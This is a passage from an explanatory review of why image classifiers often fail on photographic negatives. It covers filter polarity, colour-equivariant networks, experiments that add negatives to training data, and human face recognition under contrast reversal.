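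Trained CNNs do contain opposite filters. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang and colleagues (2016) examined AlexNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet photographs. They matched each filter with its closest opposite and measured their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer, most filters had a nearly exact opposite, far more than in a set of random filters. The pattern faded in deeper layers. Shang and colleagues suggest that the network learns both filters because ReLU discards each filter's negative responses.

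Shang and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r), so that one filter can replace a pair of opposite filters. In a network trained this way on ImageNet, the opposite pairs disappeared from the layers that used CReLU. They also compared the weights that the next layer gave to the two outputs. If the network used each pair of outputs only to compute |w·x|, these weights would have a correlation of 1. The average correlation was 0.37 in the first layer and 0.13 in the seventh, so the network mostly processed the two polarities differently.

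Keeping track of polarity, or which side of an edge is lighter, also seems to help a network with ordinary photographs, even though it makes negatives harder. Shang and colleagues tested units that output the absolute value |r|, which discards the sign. On ImageNet, a standard ReLU network had an error rate of 41.8%. Using absolute values in the first four layers gave an error rate of 41.1%, while using CReLU in the same layers gave 39.8%. With absolute values in the first nine layers, the error rate was 43.3%. The CReLU network had more weights than the ReLU network, but a smaller version with fewer weights than the ReLU network still reached 40.5%.

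Some units in trained networks nevertheless combine opposite polarities. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe units in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, that respond to one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating the hues by 180 degrees swaps the colours on the two sides, as does rotating the edge by 180 degrees. In a later layer, a horizontal line detector receives positive input from horizontal colour edges of every hue, so it responds regardless of which colour is on which side.

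### Backgrounds, biases and borders

The weights of a real first-layer filter rarely sum to exactly zero, and most filters have a bias. The formula for linear classifiers covers these cases too. If a filter's response to an image, including its bias b, is r, then its response to the negative is Σw + 2b − r.

A non-zero sum of filter weights matters most in flat areas. A filter's response is its bias b over the black background of an MNIST digit, and Σw + b over the white background of the negative. If the weights sum to 0.9 and the bias is zero, the response rises from 0 to 0.9 across most of the picture, so later layers receive strong input where they received none in training.

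This extra activity doesn't always lower accuracy. In the informal replication of April 2017, the network did much better on negatives, 1 − x, than on pictures with pixel values −x, whose background stays at 0. This may be because filters with only positive weights and no bias give no output on −x, while on 1 − x they remain active over the background and show the digit as a gap.

A unit's bias can preserve or remove information about an edge. If a zero-sum filter responds to an edge with 0.4 and its unit has a bias of 0.5, the unit outputs 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the negative. The edge still affects the next layer, but in the opposite direction. With a bias of −0.5, the unit outputs zero on both images. The summed output of two units with opposite filters is exactly the same on both images if the units have the same bias, because ReLU(r + b) + ReLU(−r + b) doesn't depend on the sign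 of r.

Zero padding adds edges to a negative that were not in the original. Many convolutional layers surround the picture with zeros so that their filters can also cover the border. This padding merges with the black background of a regular digit, but around a negative it creates a sharp step from 0 to 1 on all four sides. At the left border, the filter (−1, 0, 1) is applied to the values 0, 1, 1 and outputs 1, whereas on the regular digit it outputs 0. Even a perfect pair of opposite filters isn't invariant there, because the negative reverses the picture but not the padding.

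Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which removes the problems with filter sums and padding. Taking the negative of an image then flips the sign of every filter's response, whatever the filter's weights sum to, and the padding is mid-grey, which stays the same in the negative.

### Networks with built-in colour symmetry

*Training or Architecture?* (2021) proves that a network is invariant to a group of transformations exactly when it can be written as a function of the set of all transformed versions of its input. For negatives, this set contains just the image x and its negative 1 − x, so a network could, for instance, process both and average the scores. A linear classifier built this way would give every picture the same score, because the average always equals its score for a uniform mid-grey image.

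Several recent networks build in equivariance to colour changes instead. Equivariance means that a change in the input changes the network's internal activity in a predictable way, so the network keeps the information about colour. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) use copies of each filter with different hues. Pooling the activity over all the copies can then give invariance. They tested the design on digits in three colours, with some combinations of digit and colour rare in training. The network had to name both the digit and its colour. Their design scored 91.4%, against 71.6% for an ordinary CNN of about the same size.

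Hue symmetry covers only part of the change from an image to its negative. Lengyel and colleagues treat a change of hue as a rotation around the line of greys from black to white. If m is the mean of a pixel's red, green and blue values, a rotation by 180 degrees turns each value v into 2m − v, while a negative turns it into 1 − v. The two are equal only if m is ½. Greys lie on the axis of rotation and don't change, so hue symmetry can't help a network recognise the negative of a greyscale digit.

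The rotation can also produce impossible colours. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), becomes (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which has a negative amount of red. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette, 2024) avoids this by shifting the hue of the picture itself in a colour system with separate values for hue, saturation and luminance. It also adds shifts of saturation and luminance, but a luminance shift makes everything lighter or darker by the same amount, up to a limit, so it doesn't swap the lighter and darker sides of an edge.

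*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including negatives by placing luminance on a circle, so that a value l between 0 and c corresponds to an angle θ with l − c/2 = (c/2) sin θ. Shifts in luminance become rotations, which are not cut off at 0 or c. Since sin(θ + 180°) = −sin θ, half a turn changes l into c − l, which turns a grey picture into its exact negative. For a colour picture, the negative is half a turn of luminance together with half a turn of hue.

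But this doesn't guarantee the right answer on a negative. Two angles share almost every luminance value, and nothing in a new picture shows which one to use. If the network always picks the angle between −90 and 90 degrees and makes four shifted copies, the copies of a negative are in mirror-image order, which the network doesn't treat as equivalent to the original order. With two copies, the set is the picture and its negative, and the symmetry is exact.

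The 2026 network was tested on changes of lighting and other colour shifts, but not on negatives. When trained on pictures of objects in medium light and tested in low light, it had an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Its designers note that built-in colour symmetry can lower accuracy when colours hardly differ between training and testing.

### What regular images leave open

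Ordinary CNNs and MLPs lie between linear classifiers, which are bound to fail on negatives, and networks with built-in invariance. Their answers on negatives depend on what they learn, and regular MNIST digits barely constrain those answers.

Suppose a classifier f labels regular digits well. Since the strokes are thin, the mean pixel value of a regular digit is below ½ and that of its negative is above ½. A second classifier gives the answer f(x) if the mean is below ½ and f(1 − x) if it is above. A third adds 1 to the second classifier's answer whenever the mean is above ½, with 9 becoming 0. A fourth answers "1" to every picture with a mean above ½. All three make the same predictions as f on regular digits, so we could never distinguish the four using regular digits alone, however many we had. But the second is as accurate on negatives as f is on regular digits, the third is nearly always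 wrong on them, and the fourth is right only on ones. Hosseini and colleagues have trained networks that behave like the second and third.

The architecture and the training algorithm therefore determine which of these functions a network learns. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, which is why the green-only network of Elavarthi and colleagues kept its random starting weights for red and blue. In a linear classifier or an MLP, the weights for pixels that are black in every training digit also keep their starting values, unless training penalises large weights. Those pixels are white in the negative, so the untrained weights take full effect, and chance affects the answers on negatives far more than those on regular digits.

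Photographs, which contain both polarities, leave less freedom, because no simple brightness rule separates them from their negatives.

### Failure without memorisation

The softmax classifier fails on every negative even though it is too small to store its training set, so failure on negatives isn't enough to show memorisation. On MNIST it has 10 × 784 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters. Hosseini and colleagues held out a fifth of the 60,000 training digits, which left 48,000 pictures with about 37.6 million pixel values. The classifier has only as many weights as ten of those pictures have pixels. It also has only about one parameter for every six pictures, too few to fit arbitrary labels if that takes roughly one parameter per picture, as in the model by Iurada and colleagues.

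MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units scored about 8% on negatives in the same experiments. The smaller MLP has about 795,000 parameters, a hundred times as many as the softmax classifier and easily enough to fit arbitrary labels for 48,000 pictures. If greater capacity to memorise caused the failure, the MLPs should have done no better than the softmax classifier, but they did slightly better.

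Deep networks could still memorise training pictures and fail on negatives for a separate reason. But the effect of edge filters and ReLU doesn't depend on whether a network memorises. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) found that CNNs trained on random labels, which they can fit only by memorising, have first layers very similar to those of CNNs trained on true labels. A negative reverses the sign of an edge response in both kinds of network.

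Memorising doesn't guarantee failure on negatives either. A nearest-neighbour program memorises its training images, but if it first inverts every picture whose mean pixel value is above ½, it always gives a digit and its negative the same label.

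## Experiments that add negatives to the training data

Training a network on regular images barely constrains how it classifies negatives, so several researchers have added negatives to the training set to see what networks learn from them. On MNIST, a CNN trained on the negatives of nine digits can recognise nearly all the negatives of the tenth, but in the main experiment this worked only with batch normalisation.

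### Three networks that agree on regular images

In their 2018 follow-up, Hosseini and colleagues used a small version of VGG with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and included batch normalisation unless they were testing its effect. They trained it in three ways: on regular images alone, on regular images and correctly labelled negatives, and on regular images and negatives with shifted labels. For the shifted labels, the negative of an image from class i got the label (i + 1) mod 10, so the negative of a 3 was labelled 4 and the negative of a car was labelled bird.

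| Negatives in CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy on regular test images | Accuracy on negatives | Negatives given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 38.7% | not reported |
| Correctly labelled | 78.3% | 78.5% | not reported |
| Shifted labels | 75.4% | 4.2% | 75.7% |

The three networks differed by less than 5 points on regular images but by up to 74 points on negatives. The contrast was greater on MNIST, where all three scored 99.5% on regular digits but 28.3%, 99.5% and 0% on negatives.

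The third network had to detect polarity as well as the kind of object. On MNIST the background is enough to identify polarity, but the network also detected it in new photographs, so it must have learned more general signs. When the network gave a negative either its true label or the shifted one, it gave the true label only about one time in twenty. It gave the shifted label to most of the regular images that it newly misclassified, as if they were negatives.

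Hosseini and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in shape bias, the preference people show for grouping objects by shape over colour. The same architecture can learn to ignore polarity or to rely on it, depending on the labels. MLPs could also do both on MNIST, so the ability to fit negatives in the training data doesn't distinguish CNNs from MLPs.

### Negatives of a class held out of training

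A harder test is whether a network trained on negatives of some classes can recognise negatives of another. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on all the regular images from ten classes and the negatives from nine of them, then tested the networks on negatives from the tenth. They repeated this with each class held out in turn and averaged the scores.

| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Accuracy with no negatives in training | Accuracy on the held-out class's negatives |
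|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | No | 8% | 0% |
| MNIST, MLP | Yes | 8% | 0% |
| MNIST, CNN | No | 12.2% | 0% |
| MNIST, CNN | Yes | 28.3% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | No | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | Yes | 38.7% | 75.8% |

This design tests the 2017 account, in which memorisation means matching an image to nearby training pictures. Two negatives are as far apart as their originals, because (1 − x) − (1 − y) = y − x. So if 9 is the held-out class, the negative of a 9 is close to the negatives of similar-looking 4s and 7s, but far from every regular 9 because the backgrounds differ. A rule that compares raw pixels would classify it as a 4 or a 7, and would score about 0% overall.

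The MLPs and the CNN without batch normalisation scored 0%, but this doesn't prove that they matched pixels. No negative in their training set had the label 9, so they could also have learned that a light background rules out a 9. That rule is a shortcut because it depends on a general cue, not on particular training pictures. The CNN with batch normalisation was trained on the same data but neither matched pixels nor used this shortcut.

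The network could still have reached 97.7% by matching neighbours if it had learned a measure of similarity that puts a negative 9 close to regular 9s. But such a measure would have to capture the digit's shape regardless of polarity, which is much of what the March 2017 paper said networks fail to learn.

The result also contradicts the idea that networks need concepts imported from other models, since the training set still consisted only of pictures and labels. But the researchers had to supply and label the negatives. The experiment refutes the claim that a CNN can't learn this invariance and apply it to a new class, but it doesn't refute the finding that CNNs don't learn it from regular images alone. It also tested only one invariance, not the semantics of objects in general.

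On CIFAR-10, Hosseini and colleagues tested the held-out class on negatives of training images. The network labelled all of those images correctly in regular form, so a fully invariant network would have scored 100% on the negatives. The actual score was 75.8%, close to what these networks achieve on new pictures. Perhaps the cues that work for new pictures also worked for the negatives, while whatever helped the network fit difficult training pictures one by one did not. If so, the network had both learned a general invariance and memorised some examples.

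### Why batch normalisation might matter

Hosseini and colleagues attribute batch normalisation's effect to what it was designed to do, which is keep the inputs to each layer in a stable range. They did not test this explanation against others. Once training is over, batch normalisation in its usual form applies the same shift and scaling to every picture, so it can't cancel the difference between a picture and its negative. It more likely helps by changing which weights the network learns. It made no difference to the MLPs, so it isn't enough by itself. Dropout and a penalty on large weights slowed and steadied training but didn't improve accuracy on the held-out negatives.

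The variety of the negatives also mattered. The CNN did better on the remaining classes when its 10,000 negatives came from the digits 0 to 7 than when they came from the digits 0 to 3. If negatives come from only a few classes, a network can more easily learn to treat polarity as a sign of those classes.

Pictures of the CNN's internal activity suggest where the invariance arises. Hosseini and colleagues compared the second convolutional layer's output for a regular 9 and its negative, showing the five most active of the layer's 16 filters. In a network trained only on regular images, the two outputs looked different. In a network also trained on negatives of the digits 0 to 8, they looked alike. This is consistent with the second layer combining the responses of opposite filters into one that ignores polarity. But the pictures show only one digit and five filters, so they are weaker evidence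 than the accuracy scores.

### From letters to digits

A CNN can also learn the invariance from one dataset and apply it to another. notMNIST is a collection of the letters A to J in many fonts. Hosseini and colleagues trained their CNN on regular and negative letters together with regular MNIST digits, and it labelled 99.8% of negative digits correctly, compared with 29.1% without the letters. The accuracy was the same whether letters and digits had separate labels or shared them arbitrarily, with A and 0 in one class, so the letters didn't have to be related in meaning to the digits.

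Training with only 10 to 100 negative letters lowered accuracy on negative digits to 0%, whereas training with 10,000 regular and negative letters raised it to 99%. When letters and digits have separate labels, a network can fit a few negative letters by treating every negative as a letter, which makes every negative digit wrong. The training data don't rule out this shortcut even with 10,000 negative letters, but the network must still tell the letters apart. With thousands of negatives, it may be easier to reuse what it has learned from regular letters than to learn each negative letter from scratch.

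In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained the CNN on regular and negative letters for 100 passes, then on regular digits alone for another 100. It scored 95.4% on negative digits, so the second stage had not erased the invariance. When the negative letters had shifted labels in the first stage, the score was only about 30%, much the same as with random starting weights. Both networks had trained on the same pictures, so exposure to negatives was not enough. Each negative also had to have the same label as the original picture.

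They also measured how much the network's whole set of class probabilities changed between a picture and its negative. If P is the set of probabilities for the picture and Q the set for its negative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i),

which is zero when the two sets are the same. Averaged over MNIST digits, it was already low while the network was training on correctly labelled letters, before it had learned any digit. With shifted labels it was much higher throughout. The network had therefore learned to respond similarly to both polarities of an unfamiliar symbol before it could name the symbol.

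Networks did not learn the invariance from random images, whose pixel values and labels were chosen by chance. When Hosseini and colleagues added such images and their negatives to the regular digits, accuracy on negative digits stayed at about 30%. They then trained a network on regular and negative letters plus regular random images, and it scored 10%, chance level, on the negatives of the random images.

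A network that had learned to treat every picture and its negative alike would have passed this last test. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi's network would pass by design, because its first layer ignores sign. The CNN trained on letters had apparently learned an invariance tied to strokes and edges. A network can fit randomly labelled noise only by memorising it, and the memorised labels did not carry over to the negatives. This supports the explanation suggested above for the 75.8% on CIFAR-10.

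### Training ResNets on both polarities or on negatives alone

It is less clear whether training on negatives helps networks classify regular images. Gowdra, Sinha and MacDonell (2020), in *Examining and Mitigating Kernel Saturation in Convolutional Neural Networks using Negative Images*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on three datasets with and without added negatives. STL-10, the only one not used in the earlier experiments, has larger images than CIFAR-10 and similar classes, but far fewer labelled training images. All the scores below are for regular test images.

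| Training data for ResNet-50 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular images | 99.41% | 80.65% | 56.08% |
| Regular images and negatives | 99.35% | 83.81% | 63.06% |
| Negatives only | 33.95% | 43.73% | 27.96% |

Adding negatives improved accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on STL-10. Gowdra and colleagues attribute the gains to negatives counteracting kernel saturation, in which the updates to a network's filters become too small to improve them. They argue that negatives keep the updates useful by making training alternate between decreasing and increasing the error. They don't derive this from the training equations, and training would ordinarily reduce the error on a correctly labelled negative, just as it does on a regular image.

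Ordinary data augmentation is a simpler explanation. The added negatives double the number of pictures in each pass, which gives the network more updates and more variety, and the gain was largest on the dataset with the fewest training pictures. The gain may also depend on the network, since Hosseini and colleagues found that adding negatives slightly lowered accuracy on regular CIFAR-10 images, from 79.7% to 78.3%. Gowdra and colleagues report statistically significant differences, but from only three runs per condition.

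Training networks only on negatives reverses the setup of the 2017 tests. These networks failed on most regular images, although people find regular images at least as easy to recognise as negatives. Gowdra and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to converge on the input data. But they tested the networks only on regular images, so a network that had learned to recognise negatives could have got the same scores. The more likely cause is that the training data lacked the polarity used in the test, as in the August 2017 paper. Accuracy on an untrained polarity varies considerably between runs, and Gowdra and colleagues ran this experiment only once per dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

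### Whether other invariances spread between classes

The held-out digit had thousands of regular examples, and nine other classes supplied negatives. Invariances spread less well between classes when most classes are small. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) made unbalanced versions of Kuzushiji-49, a set of 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training pictures, and the smallest had five. In separate experiments, they rotated each character, changed its background brightness or varied the thickness of its strokes.

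They measured invariance as Hosseini and colleagues did, by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs for a picture and for a changed copy, but applied the measure to other changes. The networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones, although each kind of change affected every class in the same way. Showing the small classes more often helped only partly. The pattern also held when all classes had the same number of original characters and the large ones only had more altered copies, so variation within each class mattered more than the number of characters.

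Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network, without class labels, to produce the kinds of variation found in a dataset, and used it to make altered copies of pictures from the small classes. On an unbalanced version of the German road signs, this raised average accuracy across classes from 64.45% to 75.19% for one training method. Variation found in large classes was therefore useful for small ones, but only when the classifier was trained on altered pictures of the small classes. The altered copies gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a dataset of more than 8,000 species.

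Rotation is a closer parallel to the held-out negatives. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, made eight copies of each MNIST digit, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and left the upright copies of one digit out of training. They tested an MLP, a CNN and a vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another). All three did well on new examples of the poses in the training set but much worse on the missing one. Training for more than 1,000 passes didn't help, but using smaller rotation steps did, because the training set then included poses closer to the missing one.

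Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of extremely wide networks. Such networks act like kernel regression, which predicts a new picture's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, called the kernel, before training begins. The theory is a precise version of the 2017 idea that networks classify by matching neighbours.

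In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each consisting of one picture and its rotated copies. If the copies of the two classes are evenly interleaved, the error on one missing copy is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the copies. λ_N is the eigenvalue for the pattern that alternates between the classes, and the angle brackets denote an average. An error above 1 means the prediction is closer to the wrong label. The error is small when the two classes are far apart or when the copies of each picture are close together.

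Negatives are a hard case for this theory because each picture has only one altered copy, and it lies far away. Suppose mid-grey counts as zero, so that the negatives of pictures A and B are −A and −B, and that A and B are equally strong and uncorrelated. The training set contains A and −A, labelled +1, and B, labelled −1. In an infinitely wide network with one layer of ReLU units, no biases and training only in the output layer, the similarity is 1 between a picture and itself, 1/π between uncorrelated pictures and 0 between a picture and its negative. The missing picture −B therefore has similarity 0 to B and 1/π to both A and −A. The regression predicts +1.05 for −B, but the right label is −1, so ε is 2.05.

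This agrees with the MLPs' score of 0% on held-out negatives, but not with the 97.7% of the CNN with batch normalisation. One possible reason is that the theory fixes the measure of similarity, whereas training can change it in a network of ordinary width. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks might learn symmetries this way. Negatives may also be easier to learn than rotations, because a negative alters each pixel in place, which a CNN can compensate for within two layers, while a rotation moves the pixels. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries not built into them therefore does not extend to negatives.

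Other experiments found that invariances learned on some classes transfer to new ones under some conditions. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, trained seven CNN designs on computer-generated objects from ten classes, changing one property at a time. They then tested whether a network's internal representation of an object from an unfamiliar class was closer to that of another version of the same object than to those of four other objects. It was closer about 90% of the time for position, rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and about 70% of the time for viewpoint. Training on fifty objects was enough for the invariances to transfer.

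But training on one kind of change made the networks invariant only to that change, except that brightness and contrast helped each other. Ordinary changes in brightness and contrast don't swap the lighter and darker sides of an edge, so training on them may not help with negatives. Biscione and Bowers also tested internal representations, because retraining the networks to name new classes might have erased the invariance. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports that further training can disrupt invariance to position.

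The CNN that moved from letters to digits kept its invariance through the second stage of training, perhaps because digits were a simpler task than letters in many fonts. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) found that invariance to position generally survived a move from a complex dataset to a simple one, but not the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues did not report results for training on digits first and then letters.

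The kind of change also limits how far an invariance spreads. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify 50 objects, such as models of aeroplanes. Some appeared from every angle and the rest from only a few. With the total number of pictures held constant, the networks recognised the second group better from new angles when the first group was larger. The improvement occurred only for views that resembled a flat rotation of a familiar view. Cooper and colleagues suggest that it comes from units that respond to features shared by both groups. The letters and digits also share features, in their case strokes.

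### Where invariances come from in photographs

Networks also acquire invariances from the variation already in photographs, without researchers adding negatives. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) compared an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer before and after training on ImageNet. It measured the distance d between a network's internal representations of a picture and of an altered copy, and the typical distance b between its representations of different pictures. The score (b − d)/b is 1 if the alteration leaves the representation unchanged.

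Training made the networks more invariant to position and to changes in appearance such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation. Architecture mattered little for most changes, and standard augmentation added only slightly to what the networks learned from the photographs themselves. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data.

To find out how photographs of the same kind of object vary, researchers took pairs of pictures from the same class, altered one picture in each pair, and checked whether this made the two more alike to the network. They tried 14 kinds of change, including inversion. None consistently increased similarity across all classes, but each class had some change that did, most often a change of appearance. Networks also tended to become invariant to the changes that explained variation within classes. On this evidence, training on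 photographs would not generally lead a network to group a picture with its negative, though it does make the network less sensitive to milder changes in colour and brightness.

More recent work also finds that added variation helps, though it requires more data. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that nonlinear networks need more augmented examples than linear ones to learn an invariance, and that adding parameters makes the invariance harder to learn. *SEIS* (2026) measured the internal representations of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Geometric augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. It also helped the networks preserve information about the geometric changes, so they did not become invariant just by discarding it.

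In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) tried to reduce the variation a training set must contain. They trained a network on coloured MNIST digits at five of ten possible rotations, together with an operator, a matrix that stands for one step of rotation in the network's internal representation. Applying the matrix repeatedly represents rotations outside the training range. To classify a new digit, the network tries each number of steps and picks the one whose result best matches stored representations of upright digits.

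Accuracy stayed nearly level across all ten rotations, while an otherwise similar network without the operator did much worse outside the training range. The method also worked when the network learned the matrix from examples. Dinh and Deny have not shown that the method works on large, complex datasets, and it still needs pairs of differently rotated copies of the same digit, with each copy's rotation known during training.

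## How people and monkeys recognise negatives

The 2017 argument rests on the premise that people recognise negatives easily. They do recognise negatives of road signs almost perfectly, but they often fail to name a familiar face in a negative.

### The 2017 test on road signs

For the August 2017 paper, Hosseini and colleagues showed ten people a mixture of regular and negative photographs of German road signs, in colour and in greyscale. The participants assigned each photograph to a class of sign, with a representative picture of every class in view. They did not know that some of the photographs were negatives.

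People's accuracy fell from 98.48% on regular images to 97.31% on negatives in colour, and from 98.00% to 96.41% in greyscale. They made close to 80% more mistakes on negatives, but they made so few on regular images that their accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. The eight-layer VGG networks did as well as people on regular signs but scored less than 13% on negatives.

Road signs are an easy case, because their designers chose shapes and symbols that drivers can tell apart at a glance. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up images of a diamond, an inverted triangle and an octagon. None exactly matches a reference picture, but people can still match each one to the right sign because only one class has that shape. The researchers also call the test a closed-world experiment, in which participants answered "Which class the image belongs to?" and did not have to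 say what the object was. Someone who had never seen a road sign could score well by comparing outlines and symbols with the reference pictures.

The test therefore shows that people can match shapes despite reversed polarity, but it doesn't show that they need to know what the signs mean. Matching a new image to examples is also close to what the March 2017 paper says memorising networks do, although people use a different measure of similarity and readily see a negative as similar to its original. The remedy that Hosseini and colleagues suggest also uses matching. They propose Matching Networks, an architecture that classifies a new picture by comparing it with a small set of training pictures.

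People and networks also had different experience before the test. The networks had trained only on regular road signs, whereas adults have read both dark print on white paper and white lettering on dark signs. The researchers did not test people on negatives from MNIST or CIFAR-10, so there is no human score to compare with the networks' results on those datasets.

### Faces in negatives

Psychologists have known since a 1970 study by Galper that people have trouble recognising faces in photographic negatives. Sormaz et al. (2013) call this an interesting exception, because people usually recognise familiar faces even in badly degraded pictures. In one experiment in *Role of ordinal contrast relationships in face encoding* (Gilad, Meng and Sinha, 2009), participants could name from negatives only 54.35% of the celebrities they could name from regular photographs.

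Negation also makes it harder to see that a picture shows a face at all. *Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* (2022) measured electrical brain activity while people watched images gradually increase in contrast. With regular images, a response specific to faces appeared at 5.1% of full contrast and reached full strength at 22.6%. With negatives, it appeared at 10.8% and reached full strength at 69%.

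Negation impairs some judgements about faces less than others. Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005), in *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, cite a 2001 study by White in which people identified facial expressions as well in negatives as in regular pictures, but were worse at matching identities in negatives. Telling individuals apart depends on small differences between very similar faces, much like telling apart the closely related ImageNet classes for which Hosseini and colleagues doubted that negatives would keep their labels.

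### Shading, pigmentation and the eyes

One explanation for the difficulty is that people infer the three-dimensional shape of a face partly from its shading, and a negative turns shadows into bright areas. Kemp and colleagues found in 1996 that reversing only the brightness of colour photographs made faces harder to recognise, but reversing only the hues did not. They attributed this to shading, because the visual system does not use hue to infer shape from it. Liu and colleagues (1999) proposed that people assume light comes from above, and that a negative looks like a face lit from below.

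Another explanation is pigmentation, meaning differences in how much light the skin, eyebrows and other parts of a face reflect. When Bruce and Langton (1994) showed people images of three-dimensional head models without pigmentation, negation made no difference to recognition. But the hue reversal that Kemp and colleagues tested had little effect, even though it also gives faces an unnatural pigmentation, a bluish green. Vuong and colleagues reply that this result doesn't establish shading as the cause, because reversing brightness changes the light and dark areas due to pigmentation as well as those due to shading. *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* (2016) mentions a further proposal, that negation disrupts the perception of distances between facial features.

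Gilad and colleagues offer a simpler account, based on which parts of a face are darker than others. The eye region is nearly always darker than the forehead and cheeks. This held in all fifty randomly chosen face images, including those of faces with dark or oily skin. Changes in lighting alter the size of the difference but seldom its direction, except under unusual lighting, such as light from below. If the brain has learned to expect this pattern in faces, a negative violates that expectation.

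To test this, they made "contrast chimeras", which are negatives with normal polarity restored in a spectacle-shaped area around the eyes. Fifteen people, in three groups of five, tried to name 24 celebrities. Of the faces they knew, the group shown full negatives recognised 54.35%, the group shown chimeras recognised 92.32%, and the group shown normal eyes on a blank silhouette of the head recognised 13.37%. Shading and pigmentation were still reversed over most of each chimera, so neither can explain most of the difficulty with full negatives. The eyes alone can't account for the improvement with chimeras either, because people recognised so few faces from them.

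In a second experiment, ten other people saw all the versions. Of the faces that they had missed in negatives but knew from regular photographs, they recognised about 70% in chimeras and about 27% from the eyes alone. Everyone saw the chimeras after the other two altered versions, so repetition may have helped, but it cannot explain the results of the first experiment, where each group saw only one altered version. In a further test, which restored the mouth instead of the eyes, accuracy was only slightly higher for chimeras (71.0%) than for negatives (66.7%).

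Brain scans of eight people showed a similar pattern. In the right fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, chimeras produced as strong a response as regular faces, while full negatives produced a weaker one. The account also fits a finding by Liu and colleagues that people recognise faces lit from below more easily in negatives. Light from below makes the eye region brighter than its surroundings, and a negative makes it darker again.

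Chimeras were still slightly harder to recognise than regular faces, and Gilad and colleagues suggest that shading, pigmentation or contrasts elsewhere in the face may explain the difference.

These results show that a visual system can be sensitive to polarity without relying on stored images. Someone who compared a new picture pixel by pixel with remembered photographs would recognise a chimera little better than a full negative, because most of the chimera is still negative. The participants' success suggests they had learned that in nearly all faces the eye region is darker than the skin around it. A network that fails on negative digits may likewise have learned a general rule, that digits are light strokes on a dark background.

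### Objects other than faces

Most studies find that negation affects object recognition less than face recognition. Subramaniam and Biederman (1997) showed people two pictures in a row and asked whether they matched. When only one of the pictures was a negative, people did worse with faces but not with chairs.

Chairs differ from one another in their parts, whereas faces differ mainly in the exact shape and colouring of smooth surfaces. In *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing*, Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman therefore made objects that vary as faces do. These were smooth, asymmetrical blobs that looked rather like teeth, with surface textures derived from pictures of faces. Participants chose which of two blobs matched a sample, and reversing polarity had no sizable effect. In the title of a 2007 paper, Nederhouser, Yue, Mangini and Biederman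 state that the harmful effect of contrast reversal "is unique to faces, not objects".

Vuong and colleagues disagree. They tested twenty people on faces and another twenty on Greebles, computer-generated objects with similar parts in similar arrangements. Participants saw two pictures for a fraction of a second each and judged whether they showed the same individual. The pictures differed in size and position so that people could not compare them point by point. Half the stimuli had realistic or patterned surfaces, and half were a uniform white that showed only shading. The table gives accuracy for pairs that showed the same individual.

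| Stimuli | Surface | Accuracy with the same polarity | Accuracy with opposite polarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Pigmented | 90% | 68% |
| Faces | Uniform | 92% | 76% |
| Greebles | Pigmented | 94% | 83% |
| Greebles | Uniform | 94% | 91% |

Opposite polarities lowered accuracy for both kinds of object, especially when the objects were pigmented. The drop for uniform faces indicates that pigmentation isn't the whole explanation, contrary to what Bruce and Langton found. Vuong and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier study could compensate because they already knew the faces.

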